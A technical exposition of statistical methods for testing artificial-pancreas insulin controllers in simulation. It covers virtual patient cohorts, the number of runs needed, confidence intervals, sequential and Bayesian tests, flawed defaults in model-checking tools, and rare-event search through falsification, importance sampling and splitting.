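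The search stops after a long enough run of attempts without a new patient. If the chance of finding one were still at least ε, the probability of N misses in a row would be at most (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>. Setting this equal to a small error probability δ gives:

N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

Calabrese and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.001, which requires 6,905 consecutive misses. Starting from one subject, the search found 16,082 different patients in five days on 256 processor cores.

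The set is complete only relative to the model, the grid of parameter values, the search method, and the requirement that patients resemble one person. It also doesn't show how common each patient is. If the controller fails on 5% of the 16,082 patients, it wouldn't necessarily fail on 5% of people, because one entry may represent a common physiology and another a very rare one. The set is useful for falsification, where any failure is informative, but estimating a failure probability requires weighting each patient by how common their physiology is.

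### Random draws and fixed cohorts

By the same arithmetic, if a tester draws n patients at random and none of them fails, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of all patients who would fail is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. For 10 patients the limit is 26%, because if 26% of all patients would fail, a random sample of ten would miss them all about one time in twenty. For 100 patients the limit is 3%. Simulating each of the ten patients for a thousand nights would reveal a lot about those ten, but it would not lower the 26% limit, which depends only on the number of patients drawn.

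These limits apply only to fresh random draws, because the calculation assumes that the controller's design did not depend on which patients were drawn. Results from a fixed cohort that everyone reuses do not support the same inference about other patients, even if the cohort was first drawn at random. *Artificial Pancreas*, a review of meal-detection techniques, describes the standard sets of ten as random draws from the joint parameter distribution, but developers have been able to run those same patients for years. If a team adjusts its controller until all ten pass, a pass is guaranteed regardless of how the controller would perform on an eleventh patient. Reinforcement learning makes these adjustments automatically if it trains on the cohort.

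For convenience, researchers may reuse a fixed cohort even when they could sample new patients from a distribution. Resalat and colleagues published code that can generate an unlimited number of patients, but another group's paper, *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, tested an insulin method that accounts for exercise on the original 99.

Fixed cohorts are still useful for finding software errors and for comparing two controllers on identical patients. To support a claim about risk, the tester should stop changing the controller and then draw new patients.

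### What else varies from run to run

A simulated patient needs a model of daily behavior as well as physiology. Meals are the most obvious part of that behavior, and the size of a meal and the size that the wearer reports are separate quantities. Resalat and colleagues randomly vary the carbohydrate in each meal by up to 30% in either direction. Missed announcements need their own probability, because an unreported dinner with 80 grams of carbohydrate is a different problem for the controller from one reported as 60 grams.

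The wearer's response to low glucose can matter even more. Resalat and colleagues give each simulated patient sugar 10 minutes after glucose drops below 70 mg/dL. This is reasonable for an awake adult in a trial, but in a test of the overnight requirement it would stop many lows before they spent 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL, making the controller look safer than it is. A sleeping person eats only if an alarm wakes them, so the simulation also needs a probability that the alarm does so. Balmus and colleagues note that the simulated trials they reviewed generally leave out dosing errors and failures to follow treatment.

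Exercise makes insulin act more strongly. In the Oregon model, 45 minutes of exercise at 60% of maximum oxygen uptake more than quadruples the two insulin sensitivities that govern how glucose moves into tissues and is used there. In the simulation, sensitivity returns to its original value when the exercise ends, although in real people it can stay raised into the night.

Sensitivity also changes without exercise. Resalat and colleagues varied it in a daily wave, from 30% below its average to 30% above, so a patient is nearly twice as sensitive at one time of day as at another. They drew the wave's timing at random once and used it for all patients, so that they could compare patients under equal conditions. In statistical model checking, sharing one timing would be a mistake because the runs would no longer be independent. However many patients the tester simulated, the sample would contain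 only that timing and might miss the most dangerous one.

The simulator also has to model which sensor errors are independent of each other. In *Diabetes Technology*, Kovatchev (2012) lists calibration errors, loss of sensitivity and random noise, in addition to a delay of 4 to 10 minutes in most studies. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. If the program draws a new, independent error every five minutes, averaging an hour of readings reduces the standard deviation to about 3 mg/dL, and the error will hardly affect a controller that smooths its input. Averaging does not reduce a calibration error of 10 mg/dL that lasts all night, so a simulator that includes only independent errors makes the test too easy.

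A simulator can also include device faults. Zhou and colleagues searched FDA records for 2012 to 2021 and found 48 recalls of glucose monitors and 44 of insulin pumps. They reproduce typical faults by setting a value to zero, freezing it at its last reading, or adding an error to it. One recall of the last type involved hydroxyurea, a cancer drug that can make a sensor read too high. A controller that relies on such a sensor gives insulin that the patient does not need. *High-performance Uncertainty Quantification in Large-scale Virtual Clinical Trials of Closed-loop Diabetes Treatment* tests the effect of a wrong setting. Setting the background insulin rate 50% too low clearly worsened average control, but the worst patients' glucose fell just as low as with the correct rate.

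Faults are hard to sample because their rates are unknown. The FDA's databases contain millions of reports, but a report does not establish the cause, and companies and users do not report every fault. One option is to simulate only nights with the fault, estimate the failure probability for those nights, and multiply it by the fault's rate, which has to come from experience with the device. Suppose 20% of simulated nights with a frozen sensor end in failure. If the sensor freezes on 1 night in 10,000, this fault uses up 2% of the allowed failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If it freezes on 1 night in 200, the fault uses up all of it.

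### A million patients for a year

Limited computing power used to justify small cohorts, but simulating a large one can now take only hours. Ritschel and colleagues simulated a million people for 52 weeks with a Hovorka model and another million with a modified UVA/Padova model, all in 2 hours and 9 minutes on two 32-core processors. Across those 728 million simulated nights, a controller exactly at the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 would fail on about 728,000, far more than a precise estimate requires. Their controller was a simple one based on PID control, and one that solves an optimisation problem at every step would take longer.

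Large cohorts reveal rare cases that a standard cohort would usually miss. In the UVA/Padova half of the trial, 99.98% of participants met the target of spending less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL. About 200 in a million did not, and a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 2% of the time.

But the million simulated patients are less varied than one might expect from such a large sample. They come from the distribution with the one-standard-deviation cut-off, and their meals follow a single calendar modelled on Northern European life, with working weeks, holidays and evenings with extra snacks. Meal sizes depend on body weight. Neither model includes exercise.

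The results also depended on the model. With the same controller, 91% of the UVA/Padova participants reached the target for average glucose (below 154 mg/dL), compared with only 77% of the Hovorka participants, even though Ritschel and colleagues had tuned the controller on the Hovorka model. They suggest that the UVA/Padova participants differed less from one another, possibly because of the parameter distributions.

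## Choosing the statistical test and the number of runs

The requirement allows the neural insulin controller to fail on at most 1 simulated night in 1,000. The tester wants 95% confidence: if the true failure probability is above the limit, the test should pass the controller at most 5% of the time. (This differs from a 95% chance that a controller which passed is safe. Statements of that kind need a Bayesian method.)

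Suppose for now that the program draws a new patient and a new night for every run. The runs are then like tosses of a very lopsided coin that lands on "fail" with an unknown probability p, and the tester must judge p from the number of failures.

### When no run fails

The calculation is the same as for the length of the search by Calabrese and colleagues. A controller at the limit gets through n runs without a failure with probability 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when

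n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

So 2,995 runs without a failure are enough, since a controller worse than the limit would be even less likely to complete them all without failing. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the limit. A limit of 1 in a million would take about 3 million runs, which makes methods designed for very small probabilities worth considering.

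A controller can still pass the test after one failure if the tester decided beforehand to allow it. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 runs, and a plan that allows two needs about 6,290.

A test that allows no failures rejects many good controllers. A controller that fails on 1 night in 2,000 fails half as often as the requirement allows, yet it completes 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a controller would have to fail on no more than about 1 night in 58,000.

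### Estimating the failure probability

A tester who wants a range for p, and not just a verdict, can use a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. The share of failures in n runs differs from p by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Setting this equal to the allowed error δ gives:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound gives 18,445 runs. Many papers call it the Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality.

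The formula does not contain p, so it is easy to use, but it requires far more runs than necessary when failures are rare. This is because it has to hold even when p is one half, where results vary far more than when p is close to zero. A precision of 0.01 is useless here because it is ten times the limit. Estimating p to within 0.0005 would take about 7.4 million runs.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each number of failures. Suppose 3 of 10,000 runs fail. The upper end of the 95% interval is the failure probability p at which the chance of 3 or fewer failures is 2.5%, which is p = 0.088%. The lower end is the value at which the chance of 3 or more failures is 2.5%, which is p = 0.006%. The whole interval is below 0.1%, so the controller passes. With the same results, the Okamoto interval extends up to 1.39%.

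If only the upper end of the interval matters, the tester can assign the full 5% error probability to that end, which lowers it to 0.078%. With no failures, this one-sided calculation is the one that gave 2,995 runs. A tester whose software reports two-sided intervals would need 3,688 runs instead.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) explain in *What Are the Odds?* that the Clopper-Pearson method's usual name, the "exact" method, is slightly misleading. The interval contains the true value of p at least 95% of the time, and more often for many values of p, so it is wider than necessary. They still found it narrower than the main alternatives when p is close to 0 or 1, as it is in a safety test.

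Its advantage partly disappears if the tester must guarantee a precision before the first run. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives 9,701 runs for a precision of 0.01, about half of Okamoto's number, but this again allows for the worst case of p = 0.5. For a precision of 0.0005, the worst case needs about 3.8 million runs, whereas about 17,500 are enough if p is near 0.001. A two-step plan recovers most of the difference. The tester uses part of the 5% error probability on a first batch that roughly estimates how rare failures are, then uses the rest on a second batch whose size depends on that estimate.

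### Wald's sequential test

Younes and Simmons adopted Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which decides whether a controller is good or bad without estimating its failure probability. The test compares two specific failure probabilities, p<sub>0</sub> for a good controller and p<sub>1</sub> for a bad one.

1. Choose p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub>, the allowed chance α of rejecting a controller at p<sub>0</sub>, and the allowed chance β of accepting one at p<sub>1</sub>. Set the ratio to 1.
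2. Simulate one run. If it passes, multiply the ratio by (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>). If it fails, multiply the ratio by p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>.
3. Accept the controller if the ratio is at most β/(1 − α). Reject it if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The ratio is the probability of the results so far under p<sub>1</sub>, divided by their probability under p<sub>0</sub>. With p<sub>0</sub> = 0.1%, p<sub>1</sub> = 0.2% and both error probabilities at 5%, the stopping limits are 1/19 and 19. A pass multiplies the ratio by 0.998/0.999, which barely changes it, and a failure doubles it. Without any failures, the ratio reaches 1/19 after about 2,940 runs. Each failure along the way adds roughly 690 runs, because it takes that many passes to undo a doubling. Five failures within the first 500 runs are enough for rejection.

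By Wald's approximation, his test needs about 8,600 runs on average for a controller whose failure probability p is exactly 0.1%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 15,700, with up to 22 failures allowed. Jha, Clarke and colleagues note in *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems* that Wald's test has the smallest possible average number of runs only if p equals one of the two chosen values. When p lies between them, the test needs more runs on average, and in some settings more than the fixed design. In this example, the average peaks at around 12,500 runs when p is about 0.14%.

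The range between p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> is the indifference region, where the tester accepts either verdict. Its position determines what a pass means. A pass in the test of 0.1% against 0.2% is evidence that the failure probability is below 0.2%. It does not show that the controller meets the 0.1% requirement, because a controller with a failure probability of 0.12% would usually pass.

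The test supports the requirement as written only if the indifference region lies below the limit, for example from 0.05% to 0.1%. It then accepts a controller after about 5,885 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 1,385 runs. That is more than the 2,995 runs of the zero-failure test, but the controller that fails on 1 night in 2,000 passes about 95% of the time instead of 22%. Testing that controller takes about 17,000 runs on average.

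### Bayesian tests and the choice of prior

A Bayesian method treats p as uncertain. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with each result to get a posterior. The usual prior is a Beta distribution, because the posterior is then also a Beta distribution and the update takes only addition. If the prior is uniform, meaning all values of p are equally likely, the posterior for the probability of a pass after s passes and f failures is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), according to *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (2017).

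After n failure-free runs, this posterior gives a probability of 0.999<sup>n+1</sup> that the controller exceeds the limit. It drops below 5% after 2,994 runs, one fewer than in the classical calculation. A tester who believes the prior can read this probability as the chance that this particular controller exceeds the limit, which the classical result does not allow.

In 2009, Jha and colleagues made the approach sequential, which they describe as the first use of Bayesian sequential testing for statistical model checking. Their program runs simulations until the evidence for one hypothesis outweighs the evidence for the other by a chosen threshold factor T. It needs no indifference region, and on models from systems biology it required fewer simulations than Wald's test.

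The Bayes factor measures the evidence. It is the average probability of the results if the requirement holds, divided by their average probability if it does not. Jha and colleagues cite the statistician Harold Jeffreys's convention that a factor above 100 is decisive. For rare failures, this convention is dangerous with a uniform prior. The factor exceeds 100 after only 95 failure-free nights, because under a uniform prior a controller that breaks the limit probably fails on a large share of nights, and 95 passes rule that out. But a controller that fails on 1% of nights, ten times the limit, has a 38% chance of passing all 95 nights.

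What the tester may conclude from those 95 nights depends almost entirely on the starting point. A uniform prior gives the controller a 0.1% chance of meeting the limit before the first run, and the 95 nights raise this to 9%. Suppose the tester instead starts with even odds, a case that *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) works through for adverse events in general, and keeps p uniform on each side of the limit. The same nights then give 99%. Clopper-Pearson, which uses no prior, supports only the claim that p is below 3.1%. (The formula that Jha and colleagues give for Beta priors is actually the ratio of the posterior probabilities, so with a uniform prior their program would not stop after 95 nights.)

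A prior can also include evidence from earlier tests. If an earlier version of the controller had no failures in 2,000 runs, the tester could add those runs to the uniform prior, and 994 further failure-free runs would be enough. This assumes that the new version is as safe as the old one, which is in doubt after the network is retrained. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they cannot justify a prior for a system they know little about, though they accept such intervals where a prior is known. Classical tests are easier to defend for a safety claim, and a tester who prefers a Bayesian test should report how the result changes under a more pessimistic prior.

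### Tools that err more often than they claim

A tester would normally leave these calculations to software, much of which gets them wrong. Budde and colleagues examined the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. They call a method sound if its 95% confidence intervals contain the true value of p at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Five of eight tools used a sound method when the user set the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the user set the precision and the tool decided when to stop.

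| Tool | User sets the number of runs | User sets the precision |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | sound (Okamoto) | not offered |
| COSMOS | sound (Clopper-Pearson) | unsound (normal interval, rechecked) |
| FIG | unsound (Wilson, uncorrected) | unsound (Student's t, rechecked) |
| HYPEG | not offered | unsound (Student's t, rechecked) |
| MODES, earlier version | sound (Okamoto) | unproven (Chen) |
| MultiVeStA | not offered | unsound (normal interval, rechecked) |
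| Plasma Lab | sound (Okamoto) | sound (Okamoto) |
| PRISM | unsound (Student's t) | unsound (Student's t, rechecked) |
| SBIP | unsound (normal interval) | sound (Okamoto) |
| SMC Storm | not offered | unproven (Chen) |
| UPPAAL SMC | sound (Clopper-Pearson) | unsound (Clopper-Pearson, rechecked) |

These are defaults from 2024 or earlier, and some of the tools offer other methods as options.

One cause is the normal approximation, which treats the share of failures as if it followed a bell curve. The textbook 95% interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that same share. If no run fails, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to 0%. For a controller whose true failure rate is at the 0.1% limit, this happens in 37% of tests with 1,000 runs. The interval therefore misses the true rate more than a third of the time,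 nearly always because it puts the failure rate at 0%.

The same flaw affects averages when a rare event contributes most of the total. Budde and colleagues built a model with a very large value that occurs once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the normal interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance of seeing the rare value. On 44 less contrived benchmark problems, the interval contained the true average at least 91% of the time.

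The other cause is rechecking, in which a tool computes a new interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. A lucky streak makes the interval narrow, so the tool tends to stop when its estimate is wrong. In the worst of the 44 benchmark problems, the rechecked normal interval contained the true probability only 72% of the time. Even Clopper-Pearson becomes unsound when a tool uses it this way, as UPPAAL SMC did.

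Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for estimating probabilities, with the number of runs calculated beforehand or in two steps. They advise against the Okamoto bound because it needs too many runs. They consider Wald's test sound as long as the user accepts that it may give either answer when the true probability lies in the indifference region. Their tool, MODES, now follows these recommendations.

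### How bad the worst nights are

A night with 15 minutes at 52 mg/dL and a night with 15 minutes at 30 mg/dL count equally toward the failure probability. Two controllers can therefore have the same failure probability even though one is far more likely to cause a seizure. The tester can measure severity by recording a number for each night, such as the lowest glucose, and estimating its value on the worst nights.

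Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) extended statistical model checking to quantiles and tail averages in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*. The 1% quantile of a night's lowest glucose is the cut-off that glucose reaches or falls below on the worst 1% of nights. The tail average, or conditional value-at-risk, is the mean of the lowest glucose over those nights, so it also reflects how far below the cut-off glucose falls.

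Both come from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. For every glucose level, the tester calculates the share of simulated nights that fell to that level or below. With probability 1 − δ, all of these shares are within

Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of their true values at the same time. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, Δ is 1.36 percentage points. The true 5% quantile then lies between the glucose levels that cut off the lowest 3.6% and the lowest 6.4% of the simulated nights. A bound on the tail average follows by assuming that the true curve runs along the worst edge of this band.

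The guarantee covers every glucose threshold at once, so the tester can look at 54, 50 and 40 mg/dL after the simulations are finished without weakening the guarantee. With Clopper-Pearson, the tester would have to choose one threshold beforehand or divide the allowed 5% error probability among several.

The inequality has the same form as Okamoto's bound, so it needs many runs for very rare events. It cannot bound the worst 1 night in 1,000 until Δ is below 0.001, which takes more than 1.8 million runs. A simulator as fast as that of Ritschel and colleagues could complete these within minutes, but with slower simulators the method is more practical for the worst 5% or 1% of nights. For a single threshold fixed in advance, Clopper-Pearson needs far fewer runs.

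### Thirty nights of the same patient

All these calculations assume independent runs. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) requires independent draws from one distribution for a correct result. Simulated trials most often break this condition by counting each patient's nights as separate runs, for example by reporting 3,000 runs for 100 patients simulated for 30 nights each.

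The nights of one patient resemble each other because they share the same insulin sensitivity, absorption speed and other parameters. If a correlation of ρ connects the outcomes of any two nights of the same patient, then N nights in groups of m are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent nights. For ρ = 0.2, this is 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 440. If none of the 3,000 nights fails, the upper limit on the failure probability is therefore about 0.7%, not 0.1%.

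When failures are this rare, a correlation of 0.2 means that they are concentrated in very few patients. It arises, for instance, if 1 patient in 200 fails on 20% of nights and nobody else ever fails, which gives an average failure rate of exactly 0.1%. A sample of 100 patients then has a 61% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones, in which case all 3,000 nights pass. A tester who treats the nights as independent would put the probability of all 3,000 passing at 5%.

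Simulating 1,000 nights for each of the 100 patients would still give less information than 500 independent nights. The correction is also unreliable, because the formula is approximate and requires a value for ρ, which the tester cannot estimate from the results if no run fails.

Generating a new simulated patient takes almost no computation, so the tester should draw one for each run and simulate 3,000 patients for one night each. Reusing patients makes sense when comparing two controllers, because testing both on the same patients removes differences between patients from the comparison. If each simulation needs a long warm-up before the patient's glucose settles, simulating several nights per patient may take less computation. The safest course is then to count each patient as one run that fails if any night fails, and the limit on p applies to the whole period.

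Runs can share a random seed as well as a patient. If ten computers start their random number generators from the same seed, they all simulate the same nights, and only a tenth of the total runs are distinct.

### Stopping early and testing again

Extending a test after a failure makes a wrong pass more likely, because the controller gets several chances to pass. Suppose the tester plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and continues to about 4,740 runs, the right number for a plan that tolerates one failure, then extends the test again if there is a second. With up to three such extensions, a controller exactly at the limit will pass about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

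If testers can keep adding runs without limit, the guarantee disappears. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for some true values, a tester who keeps rechecking a standard interval, including Clopper-Pearson, is certain to eventually get one that excludes the true value. They found that most earlier work on their type of problem, in which an algorithm also chooses actions while it samples, reused the full error allowance at every check, which invalidated the proofs.

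Wald's test avoids this because its stopping limits already allow for a check after every run. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which give the tester an interval and the freedom to stop at any time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. Some of their sequences use a ratio like Wald's but replace the fixed p<sub>1</sub> with a prediction from the runs so far. Being able to stop at any time requires more runs. With a prediction that starts from a uniform distribution, excluding a failure probability of 0.1% takes about 12,400 failure-free runs, four times as many as in a test with a fixed number of runs.

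Retesting after a design change causes the same problem on a longer timescale. When a controller fails its test, the developers retrain the network and test the new version. If ten successive versions are all just above the limit, and the developers run a fresh test with a 5% error rate on each, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, and they will submit the version that passed.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Ten tests get 0.5% each, which raises the number of failure-free runs needed per test from 2,995 to 5,296. But developers rarely know in advance how many versions they will need. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in testing an open-ended series of control strategies, and its solution also works here.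 Each round uses a fixed fraction of the remaining error allowance. If the fraction is one half, the first version gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625%, and the total never exceeds 5%.

On this schedule, the first version needs 3,688 failure-free runs and each later version needs about 693 more than the one before, so the tenth needs about 9,900. For most simulators, that many runs is a small burden, and a false pass would be much worse.

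Only tests that could lead to a pass count towards the 5% allowance. During development, the team can run, stop and restart simulations as often as it likes, on patients that the final test will not use. Once the team declares a test final, it has to record the result, even if it is a failure, and the next version starts with a smaller share of the allowance.

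## Searching for rare and worst-case failures

Supporting a limit of 1 failure in a million nights would take about three million failure-free runs, or 35 days of computing at one second per simulated night. Estimating a probability that small with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about a hundred million runs.

A test of a few thousand simulated nights can easily miss the most dangerous ones. Suppose a controller kills the patient only when three things coincide: the patient is unusually sensitive to insulin, has badly overestimated dinner, and has a sensor that reads high all night. If each happens independently on 1 night in 100, all three coincide on 1 night in a million. The 2,995 runs that test the 1-in-1,000 requirement have a 0.3% chance of including such a night, but 100,000 patients would have about 36 of them a year. Zhou and colleagues injected faults in their insulin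 testbed because ordinary simulations produced too few adverse events to show how well the controller handled them.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three tasks for a search program: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

### Steering runs towards a violation

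In falsification, an optimiser searches for the run with the lowest robustness. If the property requires glucose to stay at or above 70 mg/dL, the optimiser looks for the night with the lowest minimum glucose. It simulates a night, computes the robustness and uses the result to choose the next night. The search ends when the robustness becomes negative or the computing budget runs out. The tester has to supply only a range for each input, not a probability distribution.

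Simulated annealing, a common optimiser for this purpose, makes a small random change to the current night. It always accepts a change that lowers the robustness. It also sometimes accepts one that raises it, so that the search can move on from a night that is worse than similar nights but not the worst overall. If a change raises the robustness from 12 to 15, the probability of accepting it is e<sup>−3/T</sup>, where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The probability is 55% at T = 5 and 5% at T = 1.

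The cross-entropy method might draw a batch of 1,000 nights, keep the ten with the lowest robustness, shift its sampling distribution towards those ten and draw another batch.

Either method can miss a failure. When a search finds no failure, the tester knows the worst night it found but has no bound on how much worse another night could be.

### The 2012 insulin pump study

Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos applied these methods to insulin pumps in *Simulating Insulin Infusion Pump Risks by In-Silico Modeling of the Insulin-Glucose Regulatory System* (2012). They combined the Hovorka model with a pump and a simulated user who takes a bolus, a single larger dose, for each meal. The simulation included four possible problems: meals eaten at a different time than planned, meals larger or smaller than planned, food absorbed faster or slower than expected, and a badly calibrated glucose sensor.

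They first searched for the worst case by running about 25 optimisations of up to 1,000 simulations each. The lowest glucose they found was 2.3 mmol/L (about 41 mg/dL), well into the range that requires immediate attention. Mistimed meals contributed to the dangerous runs, but calibration errors of 30% made hardly any difference. That makes sense if the user doses only at meals, because a wrong reading then affects few decisions. The same may not hold for a closed-loop controller, which acts on every reading.

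Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos then drew the faults at random and used Bayesian statistical model checking to estimate how often glucose stayed above a given level. About 72% of runs stayed above 3 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) and about 93% stayed above 2.7 mmol/L (49 mg/dL). Lows below 54 mg/dL were common enough in this setup that ten random runs would have had a 96% chance of including at least one. The optimiser was therefore useful mainly for showing how low glucose could go.

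The percentages depend on the assumptions that every fault was uniformly distributed over its range and independent of the others. For example, if a meal can be up to an hour late and only delays of more than 30 minutes are dangerous, a uniform distribution makes half of all meals dangerously late. If a real user is that late once in twenty meals, the simulated risk is ten times too high. Assuming independence can make the risk look too low, since a user who misjudges the time of dinner may well misjudge its size too. The 41 mg/dL result depends on the ranges and the patient model, but not on either assumption.

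### Falsifying closed-loop controllers

Cameron and colleagues applied the same approach to their PID controller in the overnight scenario, which has nearly 130 inputs. They ran simulated annealing, the cross-entropy method and plain random search in parallel.

| Requirement | Worst run found | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 350 mg/dL | 472 mg/dL (violation) | under 5 seconds |
| Never at 240 mg/dL or more for 3 hours | violation | 3 seconds |
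| No insulin from the controller at or below 90 mg/dL | violation | about 90 seconds |
| Never below 70 mg/dL | about 75 mg/dL | about 3,200 seconds |
| At most 200 mg/dL on waking | 180 mg/dL | about 3,500 seconds |
| Never at 70 mg/dL or less for 150 minutes | at most 85 mg/dL for 150 minutes | about 3,550 seconds |

This result may reflect the input ranges rather than a controller that allows highs but prevents lows. The published range for mealtime insulin is 0 to 1 unit per 100 grams of carbohydrate, whereas a later study from the same group used 5 to 20 units. If the published range is right, the simulated patient always took far too little insulin at meals, which makes highs easy to find and lows very hard to find. The optimiser also could not change the patient's physiology, so it never tested the controller on someone more sensitive to insulin.

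The later study is a master's thesis by Kumar (2016), *Formal verification of Artificial Pancreas*. Kumar tested the actual software of a controller that forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and then stops the pump, adds insulin or leaves the rate alone. The search found violations of eight of the ten properties. In one violation, the controller resumed insulin while glucose was at or below 70 mg/dL, because a pattern of sensor errors made glucose appear to be rising. Kumar suggests making the forecast less sensitive to noise and requiring glucose to pass a minimum level before insulin resumes. *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system* (Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) also proposed changes to the software, which was then in phase II clinical trials.

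Sensor errors were the most important cause of the violations, and the search could set each of about 120 errors freely between −20 and +20 mg/dL. If errors are independent and uniform over that range, the probability that every reading in a particular hour is more than 10 mg/dL too high is about 1 in 17 million. A lasting calibration fault could easily produce the same errors. The counterexample alone cannot show whether real sensor errors are closer to independent noise or to a lasting fault, and Kumar recommends more realistic limits on the error patterns.

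In the study by Cameron and colleagues, random search found the three closest near-violations. Kumar also preferred random search to simulated annealing, probably because there were so many inputs. A guided search is therefore worth comparing with a random one before anyone relies on it.

### Importance sampling

To estimate how probable a rare failure is, the tester can make dangerous nights more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. Let π(x) be the probability density of night x in the original distribution and q(x) its density in the new one. The importance-sampling estimate from n runs is

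(1/n) Σ I(x<sub>i</sub>) π(x<sub>i</sub>) / q(x<sub>i</sub>)

where I is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. The ratio π/q is the run's weight. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses the same correction for expensive computer models in general.

Suppose the sensor has a calibration fault on 1 night in 1,000, and the controller fails on 10% of those nights and never fails on other nights. The true failure probability is 0.0001, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no failures. The tester instead simulates the fault in half of the 1,000 runs and gives each of those runs a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of them fail, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would need about 526,000 runs for the same precision.

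Suppose that 1 in 2,000 of the nights without the fault also fails, for an unrelated reason such as late exercise. The true failure probability rises to 0.0006. But there is a 78% chance that none of the 500 runs without the fault fails this way, and then the estimate stays near 0.0001, a sixth of the true value, with a deceptively narrow interval around it. If one such failure occurs, its weight is almost 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.0021. The estimates are correct on average over many repeated tests, but a single test will usually give an estimate that is much too low.

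If every run had the fault, the failures caused by exercise could never appear and the estimate would be wrong even on average. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) gives the general condition that the new distribution must cover every part of the failure region that the original one can reach. Coverage alone doesn't ensure a useful estimate, because a few points with enormous weights can make importance sampling much worse than ordinary sampling (*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, 2007).

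A common safeguard is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of runs from the original distribution. If that share is one half, no importance weight can exceed 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) first locates the likely failures with an approximate model that needs less computation, then samples from such a mixture to compute a high-confidence bound on the failure probability.

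Even with this safeguard, an unsuspected kind of failure takes many runs to rule out. If half the runs come from the original distribution and the other half never reach that failure, showing that its probability is below 1 in a million takes about six million runs, twice as many as ordinary sampling. Importance sampling saves computation on failures that the tester or the search program has already found a way to reach.

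O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*, applied rare-event simulation to insulin delivery with the 2008 UVA/Padova simulator. For one simulated child, one adolescent and one adult, they varied 61 physiological parameters slightly around the patient's own values. Dinner size and the length of the overnight fast came from a US nutrition survey. They used the cross-entropy method to find a better sampling distribution, starting with a threshold for mildly low blood glucose and lowering it step by step towards the target. In 100,000 runs per patient, the new distribution produced 2 to 10 times as many lows as ordinary sampling.

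O'Kelly and colleagues report that the variance of their estimates fell by a factor of two to four. This is a modest gain, since ordinary sampling could match it with two to four times as many runs, though they also describe the saving as about tenfold. They also found that their sampler concentrated on one kind of dangerous night, in which the patient overeats. If low blood sugar also arises in other ways, this sampler would seldom produce those cases.

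The same weakness appears outside medicine. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures form several separate groups. In one simulated driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the cross-entropy method missed two prominent groups of actual failures. A diffusion model, the type of generative network used in many image generators, matched the distribution of failures better.

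### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies runs that are approaching failure. In the Fixed Effort variant, the tester might simulate 1,000 nights and save the state of each run when its glucose falls below 80 mg/dL. Suppose 100 runs fall that low. The program starts 1,000 new runs from those saved states, and glucose falls below 65 in 50 of them. It starts another 1,000 runs from those 50 states, and 20 violate the property. The estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 runs on average to produce one failure.

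Splitting works only if chance still affects the night after the split. Two copies of a night can diverge because of later sensor errors, a snack or an alarm that fails to wake the patient, but both have the same insulin sensitivity, which the program drew at the start. The simulator also has to save everything that affects the rest of the night, including the controller's memory.

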